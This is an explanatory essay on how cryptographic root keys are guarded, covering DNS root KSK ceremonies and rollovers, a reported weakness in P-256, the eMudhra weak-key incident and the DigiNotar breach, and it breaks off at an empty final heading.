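According to a popular story, seven people hold the keys to the internet. In September 2026, *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) still had a headline about a "covert process" and an introduction about a "secret group", above an IANA-supplied photograph of a ceremony. When IANA invited Branscombe to an interview, she expected a plea to bust the myths about the seven keys.

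The number seven probably comes from the seven crypto officers at each site or the seven share holders. There are 21 volunteer positions in all, and IANA publishes the rules the volunteers work under. A crypto officer's key is an ordinary metal key that opens one box, and only with the administrator's help.

The volunteers could not turn the internet off or restart it, even if they all acted together. The KSK does not control the cables and routers that carry traffic, and resolvers that don't check DNSSEC signatures ignore it. If all 21 volunteers disappeared, domain names would keep working while PTI forced open some deposit boxes and looked for replacements.

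The story is right that a small group has unusual power over the root of the naming system, but that group is mostly staff at PTI, ICANN and Verisign, who run the equipment and decide what goes into the zone.

### What outsiders add

The crypto officers unlock the HSM and also watch the ceremony. One officer, writing for APNIC, describes checking that the staff follow the procedure exactly and that every seal is intact. The officers are not allowed to work for PTI, ICANN or Verisign, and no contract obliges them to attend. ICANN therefore can't order them to turn up or to go along with something improper.

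Each ceremony ends with a discussion of what could be improved. One of these discussions led to a plastic shield that stops people from inspecting a memory card's contacts by eye. If the operator worked in private, people might never have asked about such a small detail.

Members of the public and journalists can apply to attend. The auditor attends to gather evidence for a SOC 3 report, an audit report on an organisation's controls written for general readers. Auditors can't help control the KSK or the ZSK, so they never audit their own work.

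IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides the record of the November 2026 ceremony. It includes film from three cameras, the script as planned and as the participants annotated it, and logs from the laptop, the signing program and the HSM. Outsiders can compare the logs with the film and look for commands that weren't in the script. They can't see inside the HSM, and few people are likely to watch an afternoon of footage, so the audit and the officers' attention probably provide more assurance than the recordings. The recordings are most useful if someone later has reason to suspect a particular ceremony.

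PTI held all four ceremonies planned for 2026, each with at least 16 days to spare before its deadline:

| Date | Site | Quarter covered | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | El Segundo | April to June 2026 | Added a backup HSM |
| 30 April | Culpeper | July to September 2026 | Destroyed two HSMs |
| 12 August | El Segundo | October to December 2026 | Destroyed two HSMs |
| 12 November | Culpeper | January to March 2027 | Tested HSM equipment in a separate session |

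Routine maintenance is also scripted and filmed. On 29 April, the day before the spring ceremony, staff serviced the two safes in separate sessions. The script and film of each session are available through IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61*.

The agendas in IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* show no changes of volunteers in 2026. The most recent change was in November 2025, when a new crypto officer took over one of the positions at Culpeper. Ten of the fourteen officer positions changed hands between August 2022 and November 2025, and PTI replaced two of the seven share holders in April 2024. Regular turnover makes a lasting conspiracy harder to maintain, and because most replacements happened one or two at a time, experienced officers were still there to notice anything that looked different from the previous ceremony.

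Both sites, and with them every HSM and every crypto officer's card, are in the United States, so drawing volunteers from many countries may not protect the root from the US government. An APNIC article warns that the government could restrict access and keep officers from other regions out, and suggests another site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. A site there could hold a ceremony even if an American court order or a closed US border stopped ceremonies at the other two. Under the present rules, it would need seven more crypto officers and four more safe controllers, and it would give thieves another building to attack.

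## Missing keyholders, emergency overrides and the replacement of root keys

If a closed border or an epidemic kept the crypto officers, who are outside volunteers, away from both of the DNS root's sites, the operator could still sign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) sets out what PTI's staff do when they can't get the people, buildings or machines they need. In the worst cases, they may work without the volunteers.

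### Drilling the boxes

If too few officers can attend a ceremony, the staff must tell them that one is due and look for a later date. If the current signatures would expire before then, the officers can send their deposit-box keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. If that isn't possible, the staff film themselves drilling the boxes open, prepare formal statements of what they did, and use the cards inside to sign Verisign's request. When enough officers can travel again, PTI holds an extra ceremony and gives them new deposit-box keys.

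Drilling is no use if both sites are out of reach, because the KSK is inside them. In that case, the staff create a temporary KSK in an HSM elsewhere, sign with it and publish its public key.

| Problem | What the staff may do | When resolvers accept the result |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto officers can't attend | Drill the boxes and use the existing KSK | At once |
| Both sites are out of reach | Create a temporary KSK elsewhere | After installing the new trust anchor |
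| Someone has stolen or calculated the KSK | Create a new KSK and destroy the old one if possible | After installing the new trust anchor |
| Every HSM has failed, but a backup and the share holders are available | Restore the existing KSK | At once |
| Every HSM has failed and the share holders are unavailable | Create a temporary KSK | After installing the new trust anchor |

Drilling the boxes would be much more useful to a dishonest key operator than creating a temporary key. Drilling gives the staff the real KSK, and no resolver can distinguish a signature made after drilling from one made in front of three officers. PTI can't impose a temporary key on anyone, because each resolver's operator or software supplier has to install it first.

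The operator can therefore set aside the outside quorum, which makes abuse by the operator easier to detect but does not prevent it. Detection also depends on the staff, who make the film themselves and must notify the officers. The procedure gives the officers no vote and no time to object. If dishonest staff also skipped the notice, the officers might first learn of the override from a damaged lock at the next ceremony.

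Auditors might discover a forged signature even later. IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root KSK without exceptions, for the period ending 30 November 2025. This is good evidence that routine work is done properly, but an annual audit could come months after someone had used a forged signature.

The case for the override is still strong. Without it, absent officers could cause an outage for every resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures, whereas an insider who forged a signature would still need other means to harm anyone. The override also prevents anyone from holding the naming system to ransom by detaining or bribing the officers.

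PTI could make the override safer with little extra effort by announcing it publicly a week before the drilling and inviting outside observers. It would usually have time for this, because it schedules ceremonies early enough to leave several weeks if one fails.

### The broken lock and the pandemic

PTI had to change its plans twice in early 2020. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony at El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. Locksmiths had to open the safe, and the ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late. Verisign already had signatures for the rest of the quarter, so the delay did not affect users. A larger quorum would not have helped, because all the participants depended on the same lock.

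The pandemic was a bigger problem. PTI moved the next ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo, where more of its staff lived nearby, and held it on 23 April with as few people in the building as possible. Crypto officers had sent their deposit-box keys ahead and took part by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that no further ceremony would be needed until 2021.

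According to IANA's change log, PTI added a scenario for generating signatures to cover an extended period on 7 April 2020, sixteen days before it used that scenario. A revision in November added a step for storing the extra signatures securely and specified which managers had to approve recovery operations. Under the current version, executives of both ICANN and PTI must approve a plan for extra signatures, and PTI gives the signatures to Verisign only as Verisign needs them.

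These precautions matter because a signature made in advance may authenticate a zone signing key that is later stolen, and nine months of signatures leave more time for such a theft than the usual three. PTI accepted this risk so that people would have to travel and share a room less often.

Wessels and Arends (2026) write that officers attended remotely in 2021 and that normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022. An officer on a video call can object to what they see, but can't pick up a bag to inspect its seal or take back a key that is already in the building. During that period, the officers' main power was to refuse to send their keys.

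### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had no override when it lost a key in 2025. Its members voted to fill seven posts between 17 October and 16 November, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. They used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each generated a key pair, and counting the votes required all three private keys. Two trustees provided their part of the decryption, but the third, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had lost his key.

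The association annulled the election and called another with the same candidates and electoral roll, which was to run from 21 November to 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The IACR also said it would give trustees clearer written procedures and require only two of the three keys.

The IACR required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to decide the result or read individual votes, according to its statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). A two-of-three quorum gives up that protection. With five trustees and a quorum of three, the association could have kept it and still survived the loss of two keys. The IACR has thousands of members, according to heise online's *WTF*, so it could surely have found two more trustees.

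A lost key delayed the IACR's election by about a month, because the IACR could ask its members to vote again. The DNS root's operator has more reason to want an override, because internet users can't wait a month for it to recover from a lost key.

An override would also have done more harm in the election. Someone with a spare decryption key could have read the ballots in private, and filming that person opening a safe would not have restored the secrecy of the votes. An override that relies on people seeing it used is therefore easier to justify for a key that signs public data than for one that decrypts secrets.

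### How trust passes to a new key

ICANN doesn't run most of the resolvers that have to accept a new KSK, so the normal method uses the old key to introduce the new one.

PTI generates the new KSK. Verisign then adds the new key's public half to the root's published list of keys, which the old KSK signs. A resolver that follows the standard for automatic updates checks the signature and starts a 30-day timer. If the new key is still in the list when the timer ends, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors.

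The 30-day wait protects against a thief who has the old key and uses it to introduce a false one. The thief would have to keep the genuine key list from reaching the resolver for the whole period, because the resolver cancels the timer if it receives a valid list without the false key even once.

On the day of the change, the new KSK starts signing the list and the old one stops. The old key stays on the list, and after a few months Verisign publishes it marked as revoked. The old key has to sign this version of the list too, which prevents outsiders from revoking a key they don't have. A resolver that sees the mark stops trusting the key immediately, and Verisign later removes the key from the list.

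This method works only while the old key is available and trustworthy. If PTI has lost it, nobody can use it to introduce a successor. If a thief has a copy, resolvers can't distinguish a successor introduced by the thief from one introduced by PTI. Resolver operators then have to get the new key another way, such as through a software update or from a file that IANA publishes with a separate signature. Some resolvers need this even during a routine replacement, for example because their software doesn't have permission to save the new key.

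IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes an ideal cycle of three years, with the next key on standby for about two of them. Once resolvers trust a standby key, it can replace the current key early in an emergency. But PTI generates each successor only after the previous change, which leaves a period with no standby key. Resolvers are due to stop trusting the 2017 key on 11 January 2027, and will then have only the present key until they learn the next one. A standby key would help if only one of the two keys were exposed, but would help little if a thief had taken both from the same safe.

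### The changes of 2018 and 2026

ICANN and Verisign had planned the first change of the root's KSK for October 2017. In the months before it, they started receiving automatic reports from resolvers, listing the keys each resolver trusted. Some reports listed keys that nobody had used at the root, while other resolvers seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next. ICANN postponed the change by a year, studied the reports, and contacted software developers and resolver operators who had not added the new key. The change went ahead on 11 October 2018 with few disruptions.

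Revoking the old key was less successful. According to Wessels and Arends, about 3.5% of the resolvers that report their keys still have the 2010 key, which Verisign published as revoked in 2019. Anyone with a copy of the matching private key might still be able to deceive those resolvers, so custodians need to destroy retired root keys.

The second change took place on Sunday, 11 October 2026. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, had estimated that 60 million people, about 1% of internet users, depended on resolvers that weren't prepared. If all of them had lost access to domain names at once, it would have been one of the largest outages in the internet's history.

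Any failures could take up to two days to appear, because resolvers may cache the old list of keys for that long. On Monday morning, the German newsletter Domain Brief checked the public resolvers run by Google and Cloudflare, and both accepted the root's signatures, though Google's was still using a copy of the list signed by the old key. By Tuesday morning, nobody had reported a problem with the change on a mailing list where DNS operators discuss faults, according to Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*.

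Some systems failed. An administrator wrote on a forum for Zimbra, a mail server, that servers that ran Ubuntu 22.04 or older and checked DNSSEC had been unable to look up signed domains since Sunday, which held up email. An owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key, and that name lookups failed when DNSSEC checking was on. According to JPRS, ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of affected systems.

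Nothing in these reports suggests an outage for 60 million people. Many devices try a second resolver when the first one fails, and an operator can restore service quickly by installing the new key. An operator in a hurry can also turn off DNSSEC checking, which restores service but removes the protection without users noticing. The estimate may also have included resolvers that only looked unprepared, as some did in 2017. Without knowing how much each of these contributed, we can't take the lack of such an outage as proof that nearly every resolver was ready.

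### When someone can calculate the key

All these safeguards work only if an attacker has to get the private key from its custodians. Someone who can calculate it from the public key doesn't need a smartcard or an accomplice, so a quorum gives no protection, and the seals and recordings show nothing unusual. Under IANA's recovery procedure, this kind of "independent derivation" counts as a compromise, and one of the first steps afterwards is to choose the new key's algorithm and length.

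In December 2026 this became urgent for P-256, the elliptic-curve key type that Bruce Schneier had heard was broken. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography. The agency and two other US government bodies also said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting cryptography now in use, but they did not name an algorithm.

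The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting CA keys 102 days later, on 15 March 2027, if they use P-256. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning.

In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) reports that the rule affects 340 CA certificates belonging to eight of the 43 organisations whose CAs Chrome trusts. About 23% of unexpired website certificates depend on them by Hurst's count, and about 25% by Chrome's. Chrome will still accept websites' own P-256 keys, though Google strongly encourages sites to replace those too. Replacing CA keys first makes sense, because someone who calculated a site's key could impersonate only that site.

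Nobody has publicly said what the discovery is, so the evidence against P-256 remains indirect. That evidence is more convincing because Chrome's decision creates work for Google itself. Google's CA, Google Trust Services, issued about two thirds of the affected certificates and now has to change its systems during weeks when many companies avoid making changes.

Ryan Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, says P-256 was a sensible choice. Experts expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and its larger relative P-384 together, so P-384 seemed to offer no extra protection against the threat they were planning for. P-256 signatures were also smaller and faster to check. This reasoning left out the possibility of a better attack on ordinary computers, which might break P-256 first.

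The web can replace these keys in 102 days partly because Google can change what Chrome accepts with a software update, and partly because nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline. The CAs mainly have to issue the next certificates from a chain that doesn't contain P-256. SSL.com already has 48 elliptic-curve intermediates with larger keys and only four with P-256. All nine of Google Trust Services' elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256, so it has to switch to RSA or set up new intermediates.

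### The plan for a P-256 root key

The DNS root's KSK uses RSA, but its operator has been preparing to move to P-256. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (May 2026) confirmed that the move would start in the second quarter of 2027. The decision was sound at the time because P-256 was the recommended choice for DNSSEC, all major resolver software supported it, and its short signatures kept DNS answers small.

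Most of the criticism in the public consultation concerned Verisign's plan to shorten its RSA zone signing key from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. For about two years, the root would have both an RSA key and a P-256 key, and answers would carry signatures of both types. The shorter RSA key would keep almost all answers below 1,232 bytes.

Critics said this would reduce the key's strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. Each bit of strength doubles the work of an attack, so the longer key would take between 65,000 and four million times as much work to break as the shorter one. ICANN replied that each key would be exposed for only about 110 days, too short a time for anyone to break it with current capabilities. ICANN's security advisers agreed the reduction was advisable, but asked for an independent estimate of the cost of an attack.

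ICANN has apparently not announced any change since Chrome's decision, so its published plan is still to create a P-256 root key. It should reconsider, because keeping the RSA key alongside the new one would not protect resolvers, which generally accept a valid signature from either of two trusted keys. Anyone able to break P-256 could forge the root's data as soon as resolvers trusted the new key, about two years before the RSA key was due to retire.

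Changing the plan now would be fairly easy, because PTI has not yet generated the key. DNSSEC already has a standard for P-384, whose signatures are 96 bytes long instead of 64. A quantum-resistant key would be harder to use, because even the smallest version of ML-DSA has signatures of about 2,400 bytes, nearly twice the limit for a whole answer. ICANN could also stay with RSA until a more compact quantum-resistant method is ready, which would avoid changing the algorithm twice in a few years.

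Organisations have benefited before from waiting to change cryptographic methods. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recalls in CircleID's *What the NSA’s New Cryptographic Advisory Means for Internet Security* that in 2005 the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves, but ten years later advised those that had not moved to save their money for quantum-resistant methods.

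An RSA key at the root doesn't protect the domains below it, however. Verisign has already moved .com and .net to elliptic-curve keys of the type ICANN proposes for the root. Someone who could break those keys could forge answers for any name in .com without breaking the KSK. Verisign could replace them much faster than the root key can be replaced, because resolvers verify them through the root and don't have to install anything. ICANN notes that an operator at that level can complete a key change within days.

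## How certificate authorities generate and guard their keys

A CA can replace most of its keys without anyone installing anything, because browsers accept an intermediate key once a trusted root key has signed it. This is the main reason CAs keep their root keys offline and issue certificates from intermediates.

### What each compromise would cost

Someone with a copy of an intermediate key can usually forge a certificate for any website. A copy of the root key would let them do little more harm to any one site, but the CA would have to recover differently. If a thief copies an intermediate key, the CA uses its root to revoke that intermediate and certify a new one. Browser makers block the old one, and every customer whose certificate depends on it needs a replacement. This is a lot of work for a large CA, but it can be finished within days.

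No key above the root can revoke it. A thief with the root key could certify new intermediates as fast as browsers blocked the old ones, so browser and operating system makers would have to remove the root from their software. Devices that no longer get updates would still trust it. The CA would also need a new root, which can take years to reach everyone. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues free certificates, created its first root in 2015. Until 2024, it relied on a signature from an older CA so that old Android phones would accept its certificates.

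A CA uses its root key only occasionally, to certify intermediates and sign lists of revoked ones, so it can keep the key in a safe and gather several people whenever it needs a signature. But intermediate keys have to stay unlocked for daily issuance.

### Rules for roots and rules for intermediates

CAs and browser makers agree on minimum standards in an industry group called the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum can't punish anyone, but root programs require CAs to follow its rules and to pass an audit every year. Its *Baseline Requirements* and its companion rules on network security treat a CA's root keys more strictly than its own intermediates:

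| Rule | Root keys | The CA's own intermediate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a written script when generating the key | Required | Recommended |
| Have an auditor watch, or film the whole process | Required | Recommended |
| Get an auditor's report on the ceremony | Required | Not required |
| Use trusted staff, multi-person control and split knowledge in a secure room | Required | Required |
| Keep the key in an HSM certified to FIPS 140 Level 3 or an equivalent | Required | Required |
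| Have at least two people back up, store or recover the key | Required | Required |
| Keep the signing system off all networks | Required | Not required |
| Have a person give a direct command for each certificate | Required | Not required |

If another organisation runs an intermediate under the CA's root, the script, the witnessing and the auditor's report are compulsory for that key too.

The rules require at least two people and let each CA decide whether to set a larger quorum. They don't require any of the keyholders to come from outside the CA.

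The lighter treatment of intermediate keys makes sense for recovery, because CAs create intermediates more often and can replace them more easily than roots. But anyone who obtains an intermediate key can forge certificates without the root key.

### Let's Encrypt's newest roots

In September 2025, Let's Encrypt held a ceremony to generate two new roots, called YE and YR, and six intermediates. One root uses elliptic-curve keys and the other uses RSA. The roots are valid for 20 years and the intermediates for three. Let's Encrypt also signed the new roots with its older ones, so devices that haven't installed YE and YR can still accept certificates that depend on them.

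Let's Encrypt publishes its ceremony software. After the HSM generates a key pair, the program has it sign a random value and checks the signature against the new public key to confirm that the private and public keys match. When the program later needs a key for signing, it looks for one with both the right label and the right public key, so it can't select the wrong key when two have the same label. For its 2020 root, Let's Encrypt also published a rehearsal that anyone could run on a simulated HSM with throwaway keys.

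A CA's own staff normally unlock its root key, so its management could in principle order every keyholder to cooperate. Unlike the DNS root's operator, a CA can hold its key ceremonies in private, with only its employees and an auditor it pays present.

The web can tolerate this because it does not depend on any single CA. Browser makers can stop trusting a CA and its customers can switch to another, but DNS resolvers have no alternative root. Outside checks on CAs therefore come mostly from root programs, and mostly after something has gone wrong.

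### eMudhra's eight keys

On 17 October 2026, a researcher calling himself Wayne told four root programs that he had the private keys of eight intermediate CAs belonging to eMudhra. The Bengaluru company was one of very few Indian CAs that the major browsers trusted (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). As proof, Wayne had used each key to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne", which is available on the incident website, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). He got the keys without breaking into anything, because anyone could work them out from the public certificates.

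Helme (2026) explains in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that six of the intermediates could certify websites and two could certify software publishers. They used P-384 keys, which should be stronger than the P-256 keys that Chrome will soon reject from CAs. A P-384 private key should be a random number of about 116 digits. eMudhra's were all below 256, and one was 4. A sound generator would produce a number that small about once in 10¹¹³ attempts, so bad luck can't explain even one of them.

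Attackers had misused CAs' keys before, but *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026) describes this as the first full compromise of private keys that could issue trusted web certificates. Investigators can usually look for a thief and a date, but here anyone who examined the certificates during the previous 17 months could have obtained the keys, and examining a public certificate leaves no trace. India's computer emergency team had seen no malicious use by 21 October, and the public certificate logs held no website certificates from these intermediates, but neither finding rules out attacks on software that doesn't require logging.

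### A rehearsal with the real keys

eMudhra created the keys in a ceremony on 30 April 2025, presumably in India. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the explanations that the company later gave on Mozilla's public bug tracker. Some customers had to keep certain data in their own region, so eMudhra planned to send the new intermediate keys to data centres in the United States and Europe. To do this, it would have to wrap the keys (encrypt them for transport) and unwrap them at the other end. eMudhra approved a change to its usual ceremony so that staff could test this.

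The script generated a key for each intermediate inside an HSM. eMudhra's preliminary review found nothing wrong with these keys. The script then wrapped each key, unwrapped it and imported it back into the HSM, which should have produced an identical copy. Instead, the HSM held two different keys under the same label, and the staff used the worthless one to request a certificate from eMudhra's root.

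eMudhra sent requests containing the same weak keys to Sectigo, another CA, so that certificates from the new intermediates would also work on devices that trusted only Sectigo. Sectigo signed all eight in May 2025. Software could now accept a forged certificate even if its maker had never chosen to trust eMudhra.

The company's explanations differ on where the weak keys came from. It first said that faulty code led the HSM to create a second, weaker set, but later told Google that the certificates were for the re-imported copies. If the HSM generated the weak keys, every other key from it is suspect, whereas its random number generator may be fine if the script damaged the keys during re-import. The later explanation seems more likely, because a number made up almost entirely of zeros looks like a copying error, and the same HSM had apparently just produced sound keys.

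The HSM did contain a clue, because it held two keys with the same label for each intermediate. The people at the ceremony had created both keys and knew about them, but eMudhra says they didn't realise that the two were different.

### Audits and a possible early warning

The keys came from certified HSMs and, according to OpenNET, passed an independent audit. The auditor need not have been careless, because an auditor's report on a ceremony covers whether the CA followed its script and protected the key, and the staff apparently did follow the script they had approved. Because Sectigo also signed the intermediates, a plain reading of the *Baseline Requirements* would require a script, a witness or film, and an auditor's report for these keys, and all three could have been in order.

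Other compliance checks did find smaller errors. In *eMudhra* (naveen.ml, 2025), a report posted on Mozilla's tracker, the company admitted that it had published an intermediate certificate two days late. It had generated the certificate on 30 April, the day of the ceremony.

Five weeks after the ceremony, Sectigo reported a fault in eMudhra's revocation lists. eMudhra found that it had signed the lists for six intermediates with the wrong key configuration, so software that checked the lists would reject their signatures, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2025).

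These may well have been the six website intermediates with weak keys. The number matches, Sectigo was involved, and Mozilla's file on the 2026 incident links to the earlier case. Two keys under one label would also explain the fault. If eMudhra's software looked up a key by its label and found the sound one, its signatures wouldn't match the weak public key in the certificate. But eMudhra hasn't confirmed the connection. If the cases were connected, investigating why the signatures failed could have exposed the weak keys 16 months before Wayne did.

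### Blocking the keys and removing the roots

Google received Wayne's report at 18:05 UTC on a Saturday, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Chrome blocked the intermediates that evening, Firefox a few hours later, Apple on Monday, and Microsoft on Tuesday. Chrome's block applied to the keys, so it covered the certificates from both Sectigo and eMudhra. It didn't require users to update or restart their browsers.

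eMudhra says it revoked the intermediates within 14 hours of confirming the problem. The *Baseline Requirements* allow seven days. But most software other than browsers doesn't check by default whether a CA has revoked a certificate. Helme gives examples such as the download tool curl and programs written in Python or Java. These programs use a stored list of trusted roots, so their makers had to release updates, as the developers of Go, Node.js and several Linux distributions did.

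Mozilla and Google also removed the root above the weak intermediates, because they could no longer be confident about how eMudhra had handled its other keys. Blocking the eight known keys alone would have made them useless in browsers, and intermediates exist so that damage can be limited in this way.

Removing a root also affects websites whose own certificates have nothing wrong with them. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) lists complaints that two Indian government websites wouldn't load. Mozilla's staff closed these complaints as duplicates of the eMudhra case. The Indian government had called the domestic impact "very limited" and set up a team to investigate, according to The New Indian Express' *Government sets up special team to probe eMudhra security incident* (2026).

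eMudhra had another root in Chrome, and Google treated it more gently. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that eMudhra's answers about its key handling had not shown convincingly that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. Chrome would therefore reject certificates under this root if they first appeared in a public log after 16 November 2026, while older ones would keep working. This gave existing customers time to move. It was a sensible compromise, because outsiders can test for keys as weak as these eight but can't rule out subtler faults in software they have never seen.

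### Why eMudhra left the business

On 22 October, five days after Wayne's report, eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to withdraw voluntarily from the global website certificate business. The chairman, V. Srinivasan, blamed the rising cost of complying with security rules and data sovereignty requirements, and competition from large providers that give certificates away. He also said that social media had brought attention "out of proportion" to the size of the business (Otto, 2026, *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*).

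The SSL/TLS certificate business brought in about 1% of eMudhra's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys* (2026), but the company's shares fell 40% in the two days after the disclosure. On those figures, giving up the business to protect the rest of the company's revenue was an easy decision. eMudhra's main business, electronic signatures, also depends on customers trusting its handling of keys.

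The chairman's reasons are plausible, since free certificates had made this a hard market for small CAs, but they don't explain the timing. Mozilla and Google had already decided to remove one root, and Google was reviewing the other. To stay, eMudhra had to persuade the root programs that its remaining keys were sound, and by November it hadn't done so.

eMudhra has promised to publish a full analysis of the cause. On 30 October it appointed the accounting firm KPMG as an outside reviewer, according to Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). Mozilla's case was still open on 10 November.

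### Checks that could have caught it

Witnesses can confirm that the staff followed the script, that the seals were intact and that nobody was alone with the hardware security module (HSM). The private key is hidden from them, as it should be. At eMudhra the fault was in the script, so a larger quorum would have carried out the same faulty steps.

The simplest useful check would have been to compare public keys, since a key that is wrapped and unwrapped correctly keeps the same public half. The staff could have displayed a short hash of the public key before the test and another from the certificate request, for the witnesses to compare. The comparison would have caught the error whatever its cause, even if nobody suspected a weak key. Payment custodians do much the same with check values whenever they load a key.

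The staff could also have rehearsed with throwaway keys, or deleted the re-imported copies before requesting any certificates. Hochstein points out the irony that eMudhra was testing a procedure it needed because of its customers' security requirements. The test was a good idea, but it left a second set of keys in the HSM that the staff were about to use.

The checks that CAs normally make on a public key would not have caught the weak keys. The *Baseline Requirements* recommend confirming that an elliptic-curve public key is mathematically valid, and according to Helme the weak keys pass every such test. A certificate request usually carries a signature to prove that the requester has the private key, but a weak key still produces valid signatures. The keys would also have passed Let's Encrypt's test that the two halves of a key match.

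A scan for known weaknesses would have caught the problem, and one nearly happened. Hanno develops badkeys, a free tool that tests public keys for such weaknesses. In November 2025, Theo Buehler suggested adding a test for keys like eMudhra's. Hanno had already prepared a short list of weak keys that included one of the eight, and he was regularly scanning a public database of CA certificates. If he had added the list to badkeys, his scans would have found that key 11 months before Wayne reported it. He decided to look for a more general method first, then got busy with a different flaw.

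This check should not have depended on one volunteer's spare time. The *Baseline Requirements* already require CAs to reject website owners' keys that have certain known weaknesses. The Forum could extend that duty to CAs' own keys, and root programs could scan each new intermediate when its certificate enters the public database. Sectigo could have run the same scan before signing.

Scans find only the weaknesses that someone has thought of. A private key can look random and still be known to an outsider, for instance if whoever wrote the script secretly calculated it from a number they kept. No test of the public key would reveal this. A CA could guard against it with distributed key generation, in which no single person's numbers determine the key. The witnesses would still have to check that the key in the certificate was the one the participants generated.

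## Certificates issued without stealing a key: DigiNotar and after

eMudhra's keys were so weak that an outsider could forge certificates without touching the company's systems. At the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011, the keys were sound and apparently never left their HSM, but an intruder still got it to sign hundreds of false certificates. In 2026, attackers obtained certificates for Google's domains without breaking into a CA at all, by changing the records that CAs check.

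### From a web server to the signing software

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries. By 2011 it was issuing certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures, and government services such as vehicle and property registration. In *Black Tulip* (2012), Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at the security company Fox-IT reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch interior ministry. They copied the disks of 265 DigiNotar computers.

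The intruder took over two public web servers on 17 June 2011 and started using an office database the same day. On 1 July they reached the secure network, which contained the eight CA servers and the HSM. DigiNotar had put several barriers in the way:

| Barrier | How the intruder got past it |
|---|---|
| Public web servers | Used known flaws in outdated software |
| Firewall around the office network | Found a database password on a web server, and the firewall allowed the connection |
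| Firewall around the secure network | Route unclear, but the first traces are on a workstation inside |
| Logins on the CA servers | Had an administrator's rights on all of them |
| Approval of each certificate by two people | Sent requests straight to the CA software |
| Smartcard and PIN for the HSM | Used keys that were already active |
| Hand scanner, PIN and double doors | Never had to enter the room |

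According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the CA servers were physically well protected, but staff could reach them over the network from the company's management computers. The servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them. The password was weak enough to guess by trying many possibilities.

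The intruder first tried to issue certificates on 2 July, then spent eight days learning how the CA software worked. The first successful attempt, on 10 July, produced a certificate for Google. By midnight the CA servers had issued 283 false certificates, and two batches of 124 each followed on 18 and 20 July, for a total of 531.

The names on the fraudulent certificates included Google, Skype, Microsoft's update service, the CIA and Mossad. Another 187 certificates imitated CA names, such as "VeriSign Root CA". None of the certificates that investigators recovered had the attribute that would have let its holder issue other certificates.

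Prins had seen no sign of further false certificates, but the final investigation treated 531 as a minimum. The investigators had recognised the false certificates by their unlikely names, so they could have missed one with an ordinary name. The CA servers also kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder could alter them. Somebody, presumably the intruder, turned off logging on one server for eight hours. On four servers, the investigators found a total of 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Some may have come from software errors, but one belonged to the false Google certificate that attackers later used in Iran.

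### Why the smartcards did not stop it

Normally, two people approved each customer's request. An employee then sent it to a CA server, which had the HSM sign it automatically. The intruder bypassed the two-person approval by inserting requests after that step, and the HSM could not distinguish them from approved requests.

The HSM could sign only if the right key was active. To activate a key, an authorised employee inserted a smartcard and entered a PIN. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found good evidence that many keys were active during the intrusion. DigiNotar's servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which they could do only with active keys.

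This suggests that staff left the cards in the HSM so that automated work could continue, but no record confirms it. DigiNotar couldn't say when anyone had inserted or removed most of the cards. The HSM kept its log for only a short time and erased it whenever it was switched off. The manufacturer recommended sending the log to a separate machine, but DigiNotar hadn't done so.

DigiNotar also ran a CA for the payment company CCV, and said that this CA's smartcard had stayed in a vault throughout the break-in. The intruder had taken over CCV's server and used it to crack passwords, but the server's CA software showed no activity in that period. CCV's was the only CA that the investigators could clear. This supports the idea that keeping a card in a vault protects its keys, but the evidence is limited because someone who wanted to read Iranians' email had little use for a payment certificate.

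Some of the automatically signed revocation lists came from DigiNotar's root CAs, so the root keys were active in an HSM on a network the intruder had entered. The current *Baseline Requirements* forbid this. The investigators found no false certificate signed by a root, but seven of the unexplained serial numbers were on the root server. DigiNotar therefore couldn't safely use its roots to replace the compromised intermediates.

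### What the intruder claimed

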